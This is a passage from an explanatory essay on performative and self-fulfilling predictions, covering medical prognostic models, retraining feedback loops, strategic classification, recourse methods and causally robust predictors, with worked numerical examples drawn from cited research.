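Van Amsterdam and colleagues then calculated what would happen for many combinations of patients and treatments. They focused on treatments that help on average, since regulators seldom approve others. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when the treatment had an effect of ordinary size and worked about equally well in both groups, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. According to the 2023 preprint, the treatment's odds ratios were all between 1/2.5 and 2.5. The harm therefore doesn't require extreme conditions, but the calculations use no data from real patients, so they can't show how often it happens.

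The table's results depend heavily on the assumption that doctors used to treat everyone or no one. Suppose a hospital has been treating a random half of each group, and now treats only the group with the better forecast. If treatment raises survival from 60% to 80% in that group and from 40% to 50% in the other, average survival rises from 57.5% to 60%. If treatment instead raises survival from 65% to 75% in the first group and from 30% to 50% in the second, average survival falls from 55% to 52.5%. The AUC rises in both cases, so it no longer distinguishes benefit from harm.

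Real hospitals usually have mixed treatment histories like this one, and their models use many features, so several groups may gain or lose treatment at once. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work. They recommend the table only for checking whether a model did harm after a hospital adopted it without proper evaluation. Their warning about AUC doesn't depend on the assumptions in the same way, because one example is enough to show that AUC can rise while care gets worse.

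### What does calibration add?

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 50% of the patients with a forecast of 50% survive. When doctors start to use a model, the outcome rate among patients with features x changes by

(π_f(x) − π₀(x)) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where π_f(x) is the share of these patients who receive treatment under the new policy. For fast tumours this is (0 − 1) × 0.20 = −0.20. The model still predicts that 50% of these patients will survive, but only 30% do. Checking calibration would therefore have revealed a change that the AUC made look like an improvement.

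Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group, either doctors treat the group as before or the treatment has no effect on its outcomes. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions, because using it has changed no outcomes.

That conclusion is too strong if patients care about anything besides Y. If the medical centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have remained calibrated, but half the patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them. The theorem shows that the model did not change the outcome it predicts, which is what the centre would hope for here.

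Poor calibration after deployment also doesn't by itself mean the model is causing harm. If a treatment works and doctors give it to more people, fewer of them will have the bad outcome than the model predicted.

### Models that prevent what they predict

Many medical predictions are meant to help prevent the outcome they predict. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) gives the example of a woman who learns from a genetic test that she has a high risk of breast cancer and has both breasts removed. The prediction is self-defeating because it leads to the operation that stops it from coming true.

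A hospital model can lose its apparent accuracy in the same way. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, so that doctors can give fluids and hydrocortisone in time. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, the model flags 200 who have a 40% risk, while the other 800 have a 5% risk. If doctors did not respond to the warnings, there would be 80 cases among the flagged patients and 40 among the others, and the AUC would be 0.77. If early treatment cuts the flagged patients' risk to 10%, only 20 of them develop low blood pressure, so the total falls from 120 cases to 60, and the AUC falls to 0.57. A treatment that cut their risk to 5% would lower the AUC to 0.50, the same as guessing.

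Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect using a published model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. They assumed that doctors would respond to some alerts by treating patients who would otherwise have gone untreated, and that some of these treatments would succeed. As doctors responded more often and the treatments became more effective, the AUC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24. An AUC below 0.5 means that the patients who still deteriorated tended to have lower scores than those who didn't. The model still identified who would deteriorate without the extra treatment just as well as before, but a hospital comparing its forecasts with what happened might have stopped using it.

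A fall in accuracy can also be a real failure, for example because the patients have changed or the model never suited that hospital. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations, because an apparent loss of accuracy is more likely to be a sign of success when clinicians usually follow them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. They point out that the American and European drug regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus mostly on predictive performance, which can't distinguish a model that is failing from one that is helping patients.

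### What happens when someone retrains the model?

Organisations often respond to a drop in accuracy by refitting the model to newer data. In the radiotherapy example, the refitted model would correctly predict 30% survival for patients with fast tumours. The centre would keep withholding radiotherapy from them, and the next year's records would confirm the forecast. No patients with fast tumours in those records would have received radiotherapy, so nobody could learn from the records that radiotherapy works for them.

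Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of this process. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results when people use that model. The model's performative risk is

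PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a case and ℓ measures how wrong the model is about it. In ordinary machine learning the distribution is fixed. Here, changing the model also changes the data used to judge it.

A model is *performatively stable* if it fits the data produced by its own use at least as well as any other model would, so retraining it on that data gives the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that its own use would produce.

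A coin-tossing example from the paper, adapted here to borrowers with invented numbers, shows how the two can differ. If a bank predicted a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of one type of borrower and 30% of another would default. For each percentage point the bank raises or lowers a prediction from 50%, the actual default rate rises or falls by 0.2 points, because the bank adjusts its interest rates.

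| Model | Prediction for the riskier type | Their actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves the prediction from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and it settles at 75%. The optimal model overstates the risk but has a smaller average error, because extreme interest rates push borrowers' default rates further from 50%, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are less evenly split.

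"Optimal" in this theory therefore refers only to prediction error, not to what is good for the people involved. Suppose the medical centre treats patients whose predicted survival is above 60%. The average squared error is 0.23 when everyone receives radiotherapy, and 0.21 when the centre uses the refitted model and patients with fast tumours go without. No model could have an error lower than 0.21, so the refitted model is stable and optimal even though using it harms patients.

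Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error measure is smooth and sufficiently curved, and if small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. Treatment thresholds can violate the last condition. Suppose doctors treat sepsis patients only if their predicted risk is above 20%. The first model predicts 40% for the high-risk group, doctors treat these patients, and 10% have the bad outcome. The retrained model predicts 10%, so doctors stop treating them and the rate returns to 40%. Retraining would alternate between these two predictions forever, and every second version of the model would leave high-risk patients untreated. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) includes a mathematical example in which no stable model exists because the data change abruptly with the model.

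Reaching a stable model isn't necessarily good either. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under somewhat different conditions, stable and optimal models are within a limited distance of each other. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), because the data collected while such a model is in use never give its owner a reason to change it.

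### Evidence from intensive care

Balcarcel and colleagues describe how a model's prediction could become self-fulfilling in intensive care. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital couldn't learn this from its records, because none of them would receive it.

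This example is hypothetical, as is their sepsis example. But doctors do use prognostic scores to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This use makes a self-fulfilling prophecy possible, but it doesn't show that the score has harmed anyone. There is also little evidence of benefit. Balcarcel and colleagues report that few intensive care models have improved patients' outcomes.

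The best evidence concerns forecasts made by doctors, not models. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, withdrawal of life support is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States, and doctors withdraw it from between 40% and 80% of comatose survivors. They usually do so because they expect the patient never to recover. Mertens distinguishes patients who would have died anyway, for whom the forecast changed only how they died, from patients who could have recovered, for whom the forecast caused the death. Both groups die as predicted, so doctors get no signal when they have made a mistake.

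In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often recovery had been possible. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one centre, 1,431 died without a clear test of their prognosis. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors may have limited their treatment too. Small groups drawn from 38 international experts reviewed every case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

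At least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or higher in 64% of cases, and all of them did in 16%. At least one put it at 10% or higher in only 14% of cases, and all of them did for just 18 patients.

These figures are experts' opinions about events that nobody can observe. The experts often disagreed, and they knew that the patients had died. The timing of the decisions is a separate reason for some concern. Half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons happened within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake. But the late wakers may have shown encouraging signs that the other patients lacked.

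There is also evidence that careful forecasts can be reliable. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital that combined several kinds of test and usually waited at least seven days before deciding. Some patients stayed on life support despite a poor prognosis, and none of them made an unexpected late recovery. Because their treatment continued, they provide a more direct test of the forecasts than expert opinion does. But the result applies only to that hospital's cautious procedure, and these patients may have differed from the others.

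A model trained on records of cardiac arrest would learn from the doctors' decisions as well as from the patients' injuries. Suppose doctors withdrew life support from everyone with a certain brain-wave pattern, and one in ten of these patients would have woken if treatment had continued. The records would show that all of them died, so the model would predict certain death for the next patient with that pattern, and the prediction would be correct if doctors withdrew life support again.

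## What happens when people act to change their own score?

Doctors and college advisers use scores to decide what to do for other people, but the people being scored can respond too. A borrower who learns that a bank's model gives higher scores to people with savings may start to save, and a job applicant may rewrite a CV to suit a company's screening software. Some of these changes improve the outcome the model predicts, and others change only the prediction.

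*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that wants to admit the pupils most likely to succeed. Success at school is highly correlated with the number of books in the parents' home, so that number could help a model predict which pupils will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who know the admission rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

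The researchers describe this as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule f, which gives each person 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant starts with features x and can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Contestant's best response is the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Contestant receives 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected. Acceptance is therefore worth 2, and a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected changes features to be accepted whenever the change costs less than 2. Jury's score is the share of people for whom the rule makes the right decision. The rule is applied to their changed features, but the right decision depends on their original ones.

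Suppose a place at the school is worth $1,000 to every family and a book costs $10, so a family will buy up to 99 books to get in. The school wants pupils whose homes originally had more than 150 books. If it publishes a cutoff of more than 150, families with as few as 52 books will buy their way in. If it publishes a cutoff of at least 250, only families that started with more than 150 will meet it, so the school admits exactly the pupils it wanted.

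Under this solution, families whose children the school wanted all along may have to buy up to 99 useless books. The solution also depends on every family valuing money and a place in the same way. A rich family with 60 books might be willing to buy 190 more. Hardt and colleagues show that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, as they do with books. For arbitrary costs the problem is NP-hard, which means no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

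Many institutions keep their rules secret instead. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable, since rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. The law may also require some disclosure, as the European Union's data protection rules do for automated decisions.

### Field evidence on gaming

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured how people respond to a scoring rule in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Lenders in many developing countries now set credit limits using records of how people use their phones, and borrowers learn which habits raise the limit. The researchers built an app that recorded phone use, then trained models to predict characteristics such as the user's income.

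According to the AEA RCT Registry entry for the experiment, the app offered participants an optional weekly "challenge". One offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified the participant as a high earner. Others paid people to change a single habit, such as making more calls, so that the researchers could estimate how hard each habit was to change.

Participants found outgoing calls and texts easier to change than incoming ones. They changed texts, which are cheap, more than calls. Complicated measures, such as how much call length varied, were harder to manipulate than simple averages. When participants were told how the rule worked, the performance of ordinary models fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for models designed to anticipate manipulation. These figures come from the 2020 version of the paper, which the researchers have since revised and renamed *Manipulation-Robust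 Prediction* (2026).

Sending more texts doesn't raise anyone's income, so these participants changed only the prediction. Björkegren and colleagues also cite evidence from government programmes. In one study, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, to seem poorer. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula for benefit eligibility, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

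Other responses are harder to classify. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts was to qualify for a larger loan. These savers are trying to raise their scores, but savings may also help them repay.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A causal model helps explain when to expect this. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows that if a model uses only non-causal features, people's responses can change both the mix of features, P(X), and the relation between features and outcome, P(Y | X). The second change ruins the measure. If the model uses only features that cause the outcome, and these are independent of its unrecorded causes, people's responses change P(X)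 but not P(Y | X). For example, a measure of smoking can remain a good guide to the risk of heart disease even if people quit to lower their scores.

### Gaming and improvement

Hardt and colleagues' game assumes that nothing Contestant does changes the right decision, so it treats every response as gaming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) drops this assumption. Its example is a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing teaches people to program, applicants who contribute more become better engineers. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing teaches them nothing, the extra work raises their scores without making them better engineers.

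To tell these cases apart, the researchers combine a model of how people respond to a rule with a causal model of what those responses do. They define the improvement that a rule f produces as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. I(f) is a treatment effect in which the treatment is exposure to the rule. Because I(f) is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if some people game it.

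Checking whether a rule uses effects of the outcome isn't enough to tell whether it encourages improvement or gaming. An exam score is an effect of knowledge, but a school that rewards high scores may still get students to learn, because studying is often easier than cheating. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which X causes the outcome Y, Y causes Z, and the rule rewards only Z. For one choice of effort levels, raising Z alone by one unit takes 0.625 units of effort, while raising Z by one unit and X by half a unit takes only 0.5, because each change makes the other easier. People therefore choose to do both, and Y rises by half a unit. If changing Z alone became easy enough, the same rule would encourage gaming.

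### Why designing good incentives requires causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement can also discover what causes what. Suppose a procedure takes data and how hard each feature is to change, and always either finds a rule that encourages improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose an investigator also knows that exercise and sleep are directly linked, but not which affects the other.

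The investigator uses the procedure to look for a rule that would improve sleep if people could change their exercise with no effort but found it too hard to change anything else. If exercise affects sleep, the procedure finds such a rule. If sleep affects exercise, the procedure fails, because changing exercise can't improve sleep. The result therefore shows which way the arrow between exercise and sleep points. By running the procedure once for each link, the investigator can work out the direction of every arrow in the causal graph.

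Observational data generally can't determine these directions, so the procedure needs causal knowledge from another source, such as experiments or assumptions. The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the first would raise the average of the second. This holds for a broad class of models in which noise is added to each variable. It can fail when, for example, a cause changes how much its effect varies but not its average.

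The theorem applies to a procedure that works reliably, so an employer could still find a good incentive by luck. An employer could also test whether a new rule improves work in randomly chosen offices, but that would be a causal experiment. Guessing is risky even when the answer seems obvious. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctuality is not a good way to raise productivity.

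### Three kinds of advice

People who receive an unfavourable automated decision often want to know what they could change to reverse it. Advice on this is called recourse. Three methods of producing recourse each look for the lowest-cost change that meets some condition. Let x be the person's current features, c the cost of a change, and t a required probability. Ŷ = 1 means the model accepts the person, and Y = 1 means the person is actually qualified.

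- Counterfactual explanations find new features x′ that minimise c(x, x′), subject to Ŷ(x′) = 1.
- Causal recourse finds an action a that minimises c(x, a), subject to P(Ŷ = 1 after the action | x, do(a)) ≥ t.
- Improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR) finds an action a that minimises c(x, a), subject to P(Y = 1 after the action | x, do(a)) ≥ t.

A counterfactual explanation ignores how changing one feature affects the others. Causal recourse accounts for these effects, such as a vaccination also making symptoms less likely. But both methods require only that the prediction change, so the search for the least effort favours easily altered features that are effects of the outcome.

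In the hospital example, König and colleagues set the cost of getting vaccinated at 0.5 and of suppressing symptoms with cough drops at 0.1. Causal recourse therefore recommends cough drops. ICR can't recommend them, because they don't change the chance of infection. If every action has a cost, ICR recommends only actions on causes of Y.

ICR needs causal knowledge to estimate how likely an action is to work. With a full structural causal model, it can use everything known about the person, including current symptoms. With only a causal graph, it estimates the action's average effect among people who match the person on features the action doesn't affect, such as postcode. This estimate is less precise and assumes no unobserved confounders.

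ICR's condition doesn't mention the model's decision, but improvement usually leads to acceptance if the model stays accurate after people act. Suppose an action gives people a probability γ of being qualified, so that their average prediction is also γ. The model accepts a share η of them, those with predictions above a threshold τ. Accepted people have predictions of at most 1 and the others of at most τ, so γ can't exceed η + (1 − η)τ. Rearranging gives

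η ≥ (γ − τ) / (1 − τ).

If γ is 0.95 and τ is 0.5, the model accepts at least 90% of the people who follow the advice.

### GitHub commits or a degree?

König and colleagues compared the three methods on four simulated datasets, with ten runs of 200 people on each. Two datasets were abstract and had three features each. In one, all three features caused the outcome, and in the other, one was an effect of it. The third dataset was about hiring programmers. A degree and experience made applicants more skilled, while statistics from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, helped predict skill but didn't affect it. The fourth was based on a real Covid screening model and included vaccinations and symptoms.

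The table gives average results for the versions of causal recourse and ICR that use a full causal model, with a required probability of 95%. "Accepted by another model" refers to models refitted to the same original data with similar accuracy.

| Dataset | Method | Qualified after acting | Accepted | Accepted by another model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | Counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
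| | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| | ICR | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| One effect | Counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| | Causal recourse | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.18 |
| | ICR | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programmers | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| | ICR | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
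| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| | ICR | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended only improvements to the programmers' GitHub profiles, such as adding commits (saved changes to code). The model then accepted all of the programmers, although none had become qualified. ICR recommended getting a degree or more experience, and 98% became qualified.

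Even when every feature was a cause, the first two methods left about half the people unqualified. These methods look for the easiest change that gets a person accepted, and the model accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so many people stop just above that cutoff. Another model's cutoff may fall in a slightly different place, which helps explain why it often rejected them. In the Covid data, however, other models accepted nearly everyone who had gamed the first one, so gaming doesn't always fail when someone replaces the model.

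The costs depend on numbers the researchers chose. They assumed that 1,000 commits cost a fiftieth as much as one step up in education or experience, which is why ICR's advice to programmers costs about a hundred times as much as causal recourse's. The simulations also assume that the causal model is correct and that everyone follows the advice, so they don't show how real applicants would fare.

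### What happens when many people follow the advice?

If many applicants pad their GitHub profiles, a company that later refits its model will find that GitHub activity predicts skill less well than before. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study this kind of performative prediction, in which the advice changes the data. They call advice performatively valid if it still works on the refitted model.

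One of their examples, slightly simplified here, is a psychiatric hospital that decides each day which patients may go out. Let C be a patient's long-term safety score, Y their safety on the day, and E the result of a short interview, with

Y = C + U₁

E = Y + U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are independent noise terms with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A patient is safe to go out if Y is at least 0. The hospital lets patients out if they have at least a 50% chance of being safe, which is true when C + E is at least 0.

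A patient with C = −1 and E = 0 has a 24% chance of being safe, so the hospital refuses them. Suppose the hospital advises the patient to raise E to 1 by answering differently, and the patient does so on another day. The model then predicts a 50% chance, but the real chance is only 16%, because the coached answers carry no information and only C still matters. When the hospital refits its model, the patients with C = −1 and E = 1 include some who answered honestly, 50% of whom are safe, and some who followed the advice, 16% of whom are safe. Fewer than 50% of the combined group are safe, so the hospital now refuses all of them, including those who answered honestly.

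The same thing happens with cough drops in König and colleagues' earlier hospital example, where the refitted model rejects every unvaccinated visitor, whatever their symptoms. By their equations, about 13% of the people the first model rejected were vaccinated, so the advice would stop working for the other 87%.

The main theorem of the 2025 paper is that, without unobserved confounders, advice can become invalid in only two ways. Either the advice is to change effect features, or effect features influence who gets advice or what advice they get. The proof starts from the fact that if people's actions don't help to predict the outcome once their new features are known, refitting leaves the predictions for previously acceptable features unchanged. This condition has the same form as Prentice's criterion for a surrogate endpoint, with the action in place of the drug.

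Even advice to change a cause can fail because of the second route. Suppose applicants have a hidden level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and applicants with a degree are qualified if it is above 0.45. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without a degree, only the qualified are. A company that considers both degrees and GitHub activity accepts everyone who is active on GitHub, because 55% of applicants with degrees are qualified and so are all active applicants without degrees.

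The applicants the model rejects all have autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they get degrees, only those with autonomy above 0.45 become qualified, which is 18% of them (0.10/0.55). Their applications look the same as those of other degree holders. If they make up a fifth of the degree holders in the new data, the share who are qualified falls from 55% to about 48%, and the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree. The version of ICR that uses a full causal model would calculate the 18% in advance, so it wouldn't give this advice if it required a higher chance of success.

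König, Fokkema and colleagues identify two conditions under which advice that avoids changing effect features stays valid. One is that the unobserved influences take new random values after people act, as a patient's mood might from day to day. The other is that the features before and after the action carry the same information about those influences, which is true of many simple equations, including linear ones with added noise.

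They then tested the methods in five simulated settings and one based on real data about college grades. They made features that were effects of the outcome easier to change than its causes, and refitted each model on data in which a third of the cases came from people who had followed the advice. For counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, refitting lowered the share of these people whom the model accepted by about 80 percentage points in the college setting, by 85 to 98 points in four of the simulated settings, and by only 1 to 16 points in the fifth. With ICR, the share didn't fall in any of the six settings.

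### When is gaming reasonable?

Calling a response "gaming" can suggest that the person has done something wrong, usually in the view of whoever runs the system. Miller and colleagues cite research arguing that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule treats them, whether or not they improve. König and colleagues also accept that gaming may be justified if a model serves a morally questionable purpose.

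A model can also be wrong about someone. An experienced engineer who has always worked on private code may have few public commits, and a company's model may reject her because of this. Adding public commits would correct the prediction without making her a better engineer. Following advice to get a degree would take her years, and she already has the skills she needs.

A more general objection to ICR is that real improvement can cost applicants much more than gaming the model. In the simulation with programmers, padding a profile with commits cost 0.11 and gave a 66% chance of acceptance by another model, while real improvement cost 11.23 and gave a 98% chance. Many applicants would reasonably choose to pad their profiles. König and colleagues reply that an institution that promises to accept people who follow gaming advice is committing itself to wrong decisions, and that without such a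 promise people may waste their effort. This is a good reason for institutions not to give the advice, but a weaker reason for applicants not to act on it.

Whether someone gains from gaming a model also depends on whether they need a good outcome or only a good prediction. A borrower who games a model to get a loan may be worse off if they can't repay it. A hospital visitor who takes cough drops to hide a cough during screening gets in as they wanted, but puts patients at risk.

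Other people want to contest a decision rather than comply with it. König and colleagues imagine someone who can't attend an event because a model predicts a high risk of Covid based on their country of origin, which is correlated with the type of vaccine people received. Getting another vaccination might lower this person's risk, but advice to do so would hide the grounds for a complaint. A counterfactual explanation could show that the model would have predicted a lower risk if they came from a different country. ICR would never mention country of origin, because it isn't a cause of infection.

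## How can a prediction be made to move with the true outcome?

A hospital that wants to stop visitors from using cough drops to get past its screening model can remove coughing from the model, so that hiding a cough no longer changes the prediction. Or it can keep coughing in the model and advise people to do only things that lower their real risk, such as getting vaccinated. Both options require knowing which features cause infection and which are effects of it. A predictor is causally aware if its designer has used such knowledge to keep the prediction Ŷ accurate after people act.

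### Vaccination and fever

Adding a vaccine to the earlier fever example shows the drawbacks of each option. As before, 80% of ill people and 10% of well people have a fever. Half of 2,000 people were vaccinated before the outbreak. Of these, 5% become ill, compared with 15% of the others, so the overall risk is still 10%. Suppose that the vaccine causes this difference and that fever depends only on whether someone is ill.

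| Group | Ill | Well | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated, fever | 40 | 95 | 29.6% |
| Vaccinated, no fever | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| Unvaccinated, fever | 120 | 85 | 58.5% |
| Unvaccinated, no fever | 30 | 765 | 3.8% |

A model that uses both features predicts the percentages in the last column. A model that uses only vaccination predicts 5% or 15%. The Brier score measures their accuracy as the average of (Ŷ − Y)², where Y is 1 for an ill person and 0 for a well one, so lower is better. If a share p of a group is ill and the model predicts p for all of them, the group's average error is

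p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

For the two-feature model, the average over all four groups is (135 × 0.208 + 865 × 0.0114 + 205 × 0.243 + 795 × 0.0363) / 2,000 = 0.058. For the model that uses vaccination alone, it is (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 2 = 0.088.

Suppose everyone with a fever now takes the drug that hides it. The two-feature model predicts 1.2% for every vaccinated person and 3.8% for everyone else. It is badly wrong about all 200 people who are ill, and its score rises to (50 × 0.988² + 150 × 0.962² + 1.3) / 2,000 = 0.095. The 1.3 comes from small errors about people who are well. The model that uses only vaccination still scores 0.088.

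Suppose instead that everyone gets the vaccine before the next outbreak, and nobody takes the drug. Of 2,000 vaccinated people, 270 will have a fever and 1,730 won't. The two-feature model's average prediction is (270 × 0.296 + 1,730 × 0.0116) / 2,000 = 5%, which is the true risk.

| | Before anyone acts | Everyone with a fever takes the drug | Everyone gets the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% | 10% | 5% |
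| Average prediction, both features | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Average prediction, vaccination only | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Brier score, both features | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| Brier score, vaccination only | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.048 |

Removing fever stops the drug from distorting the model's predictions, but the remaining model, which uses only vaccination, scores hardly better than the 0.090 from predicting 10% for everybody. Keeping fever gives much better predictions, and they stay accurate when people act on the cause.

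Which model is more accurate depends on how many people hide their fevers with the drug. If a random share of feverish people take it, the two-feature model's score rises in a straight line from 0.058 when none do to 0.095 when all do. It passes the other model's score of 0.088 at about 81%. A hospital that expects only a few visitors to take the drug would still forecast better with fever in the model, although it would be wrong about those few.

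Leaving out the cause, vaccination, creates a different error. If everyone were vaccinated, a model that used only fever would predict an average risk of 8.4% instead of the correct 5%, because it learned how fever relates to risk when half the population was unvaccinated.

### Features whose meaning doesn't change

In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) treat the choice of features as a game. A leader publishes a prediction function. A follower then changes how some of the features arise, in the way that best serves its own aim. The leader knows which features the follower can change but may not know the follower's aim. The follower can influence the outcome Y only through features that cause it.

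A set of features S is *invariant* if P(Y | X_S), the distribution of the outcome given those features, stays the same whatever the follower does. In the example, vaccination alone is invariant, since 5% of vaccinated people fall ill whether or not anyone takes the drug. Vaccination and fever together are not invariant, because among vaccinated people with a normal temperature, 1.2% are ill before the drug arrives and 5% afterwards.

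Let f_S be the predictor that gives the average outcome for people with features X_S. If S is invariant, then for every change e that the follower can make,

average of f_S(X) under e = average of Y under e.

This holds because f_S is still right about each kind of person, and only the number of people of each kind has changed. A follower can therefore lower the average predicted risk only by lowering the average true risk.

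The direct causes of Y always form an invariant set in this game, which explains why predictors based on them are hard to game. Changing a cause alters both the prediction and the outcome, while changing an effect of Y doesn't alter the prediction. If Y is a function of its causes plus independent noise, the predictor's average squared error is always the variance of the noise, whatever the follower does. In other cases the error can change with the mix of people, as when it fell from 0.088 to 0.048 when everyone got the vaccine.

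But the leader can often use more than the direct causes. Suppose a nurse also swabs every visitor, and the laboratory test is as informative as fever, positive for 80% of the ill and 10% of the well. Visitors can't influence the result. A model that uses vaccination and the swab scores 0.058, as accurate as the one with fever, and its score stays the same after everybody has taken the fever drug.

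The *stable blanket* generalises this idea. To find it, the leader first excludes every effect of Y that the follower can change, along with everything downstream of those effects. Fever is excluded, and the number of days a person stays home with a fever would be too. The stable blanket then consists of the direct causes of Y, the remaining direct effects of Y, and the other direct causes of those effects. These other causes are included because they help to interpret the effects. For example, if one brand of swab gives more false positives than another, the model's inputs should include the brand the nurse used.

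Kühne and colleagues prove that, among all predictors that ignore the ruled-out features, the stable-blanket predictor has the lowest error under every change the follower can make. But followers may respond differently to different predictors, so this result alone doesn't show which predictor is best for the leader. Kühne and colleagues also prove that the stable blanket does at least as well as the direct causes against two common kinds of follower: an adversary who wants the leader to be as wrong as possible, and a follower who weighs a better average prediction against the effort of obtaining it. For the second kind, the equation above implies that both predictors give the same average prediction under any given change. The follower therefore has the same best move against either, and the stable blanket has the lower error under that move.

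The predictors' ranking can reverse when the follower has other aims. In one example, the follower wants to keep the average squared prediction low. The stable-blanket predictor would be perfect in one of two possible situations, but the follower chooses the other, where the error is 0.25. If the leader instead uses a predictor based on the direct cause, the follower chooses differently and the error is 0.22.

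Kühne and colleagues show that no predictor using the ruled-out features can do better in the worst case than the stable blanket predictor, provided that the follower can wipe out all the extra information those features carry. If the follower can only make that information less reliable, the stable blanket leaves out useful features. Suppose Y is a coin toss and a sensor reads it correctly unless a follower flips a switch that makes the reading wrong 10% of the time. The sensor is downstream of the switch, which may itself respond to Y, so the rule excludes both. The stable blanket is then empty, and its predictor gives 50% every time, for a Brier score of 0.25. A predictor that gives the sensor's reading a 90% probability has a Brier score of at worst 0.09.

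### Finding such features in practice

In simulations with a known causal graph, Kühne and colleagues trained an artificial follower either to maximise the leader's error or to push the prediction down. A predictor that used all the features was accurate while the follower could make only small changes, but its error rose sharply as the permitted changes grew. Predictors that used only the direct causes or only the stable blanket had constant error in a linear system and nearly constant error in a non-linear one. The stable-blanket predictor was always more accurate than the one that used the direct causes.

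They then tried the method on a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end and infrared and visible-light sensors at three positions. The outcome was a yes-or-no variable computed from the first infrared sensor. The follower could disturb the sensors at the third position, and chose whichever of up to 49 settings lowered the average prediction most.

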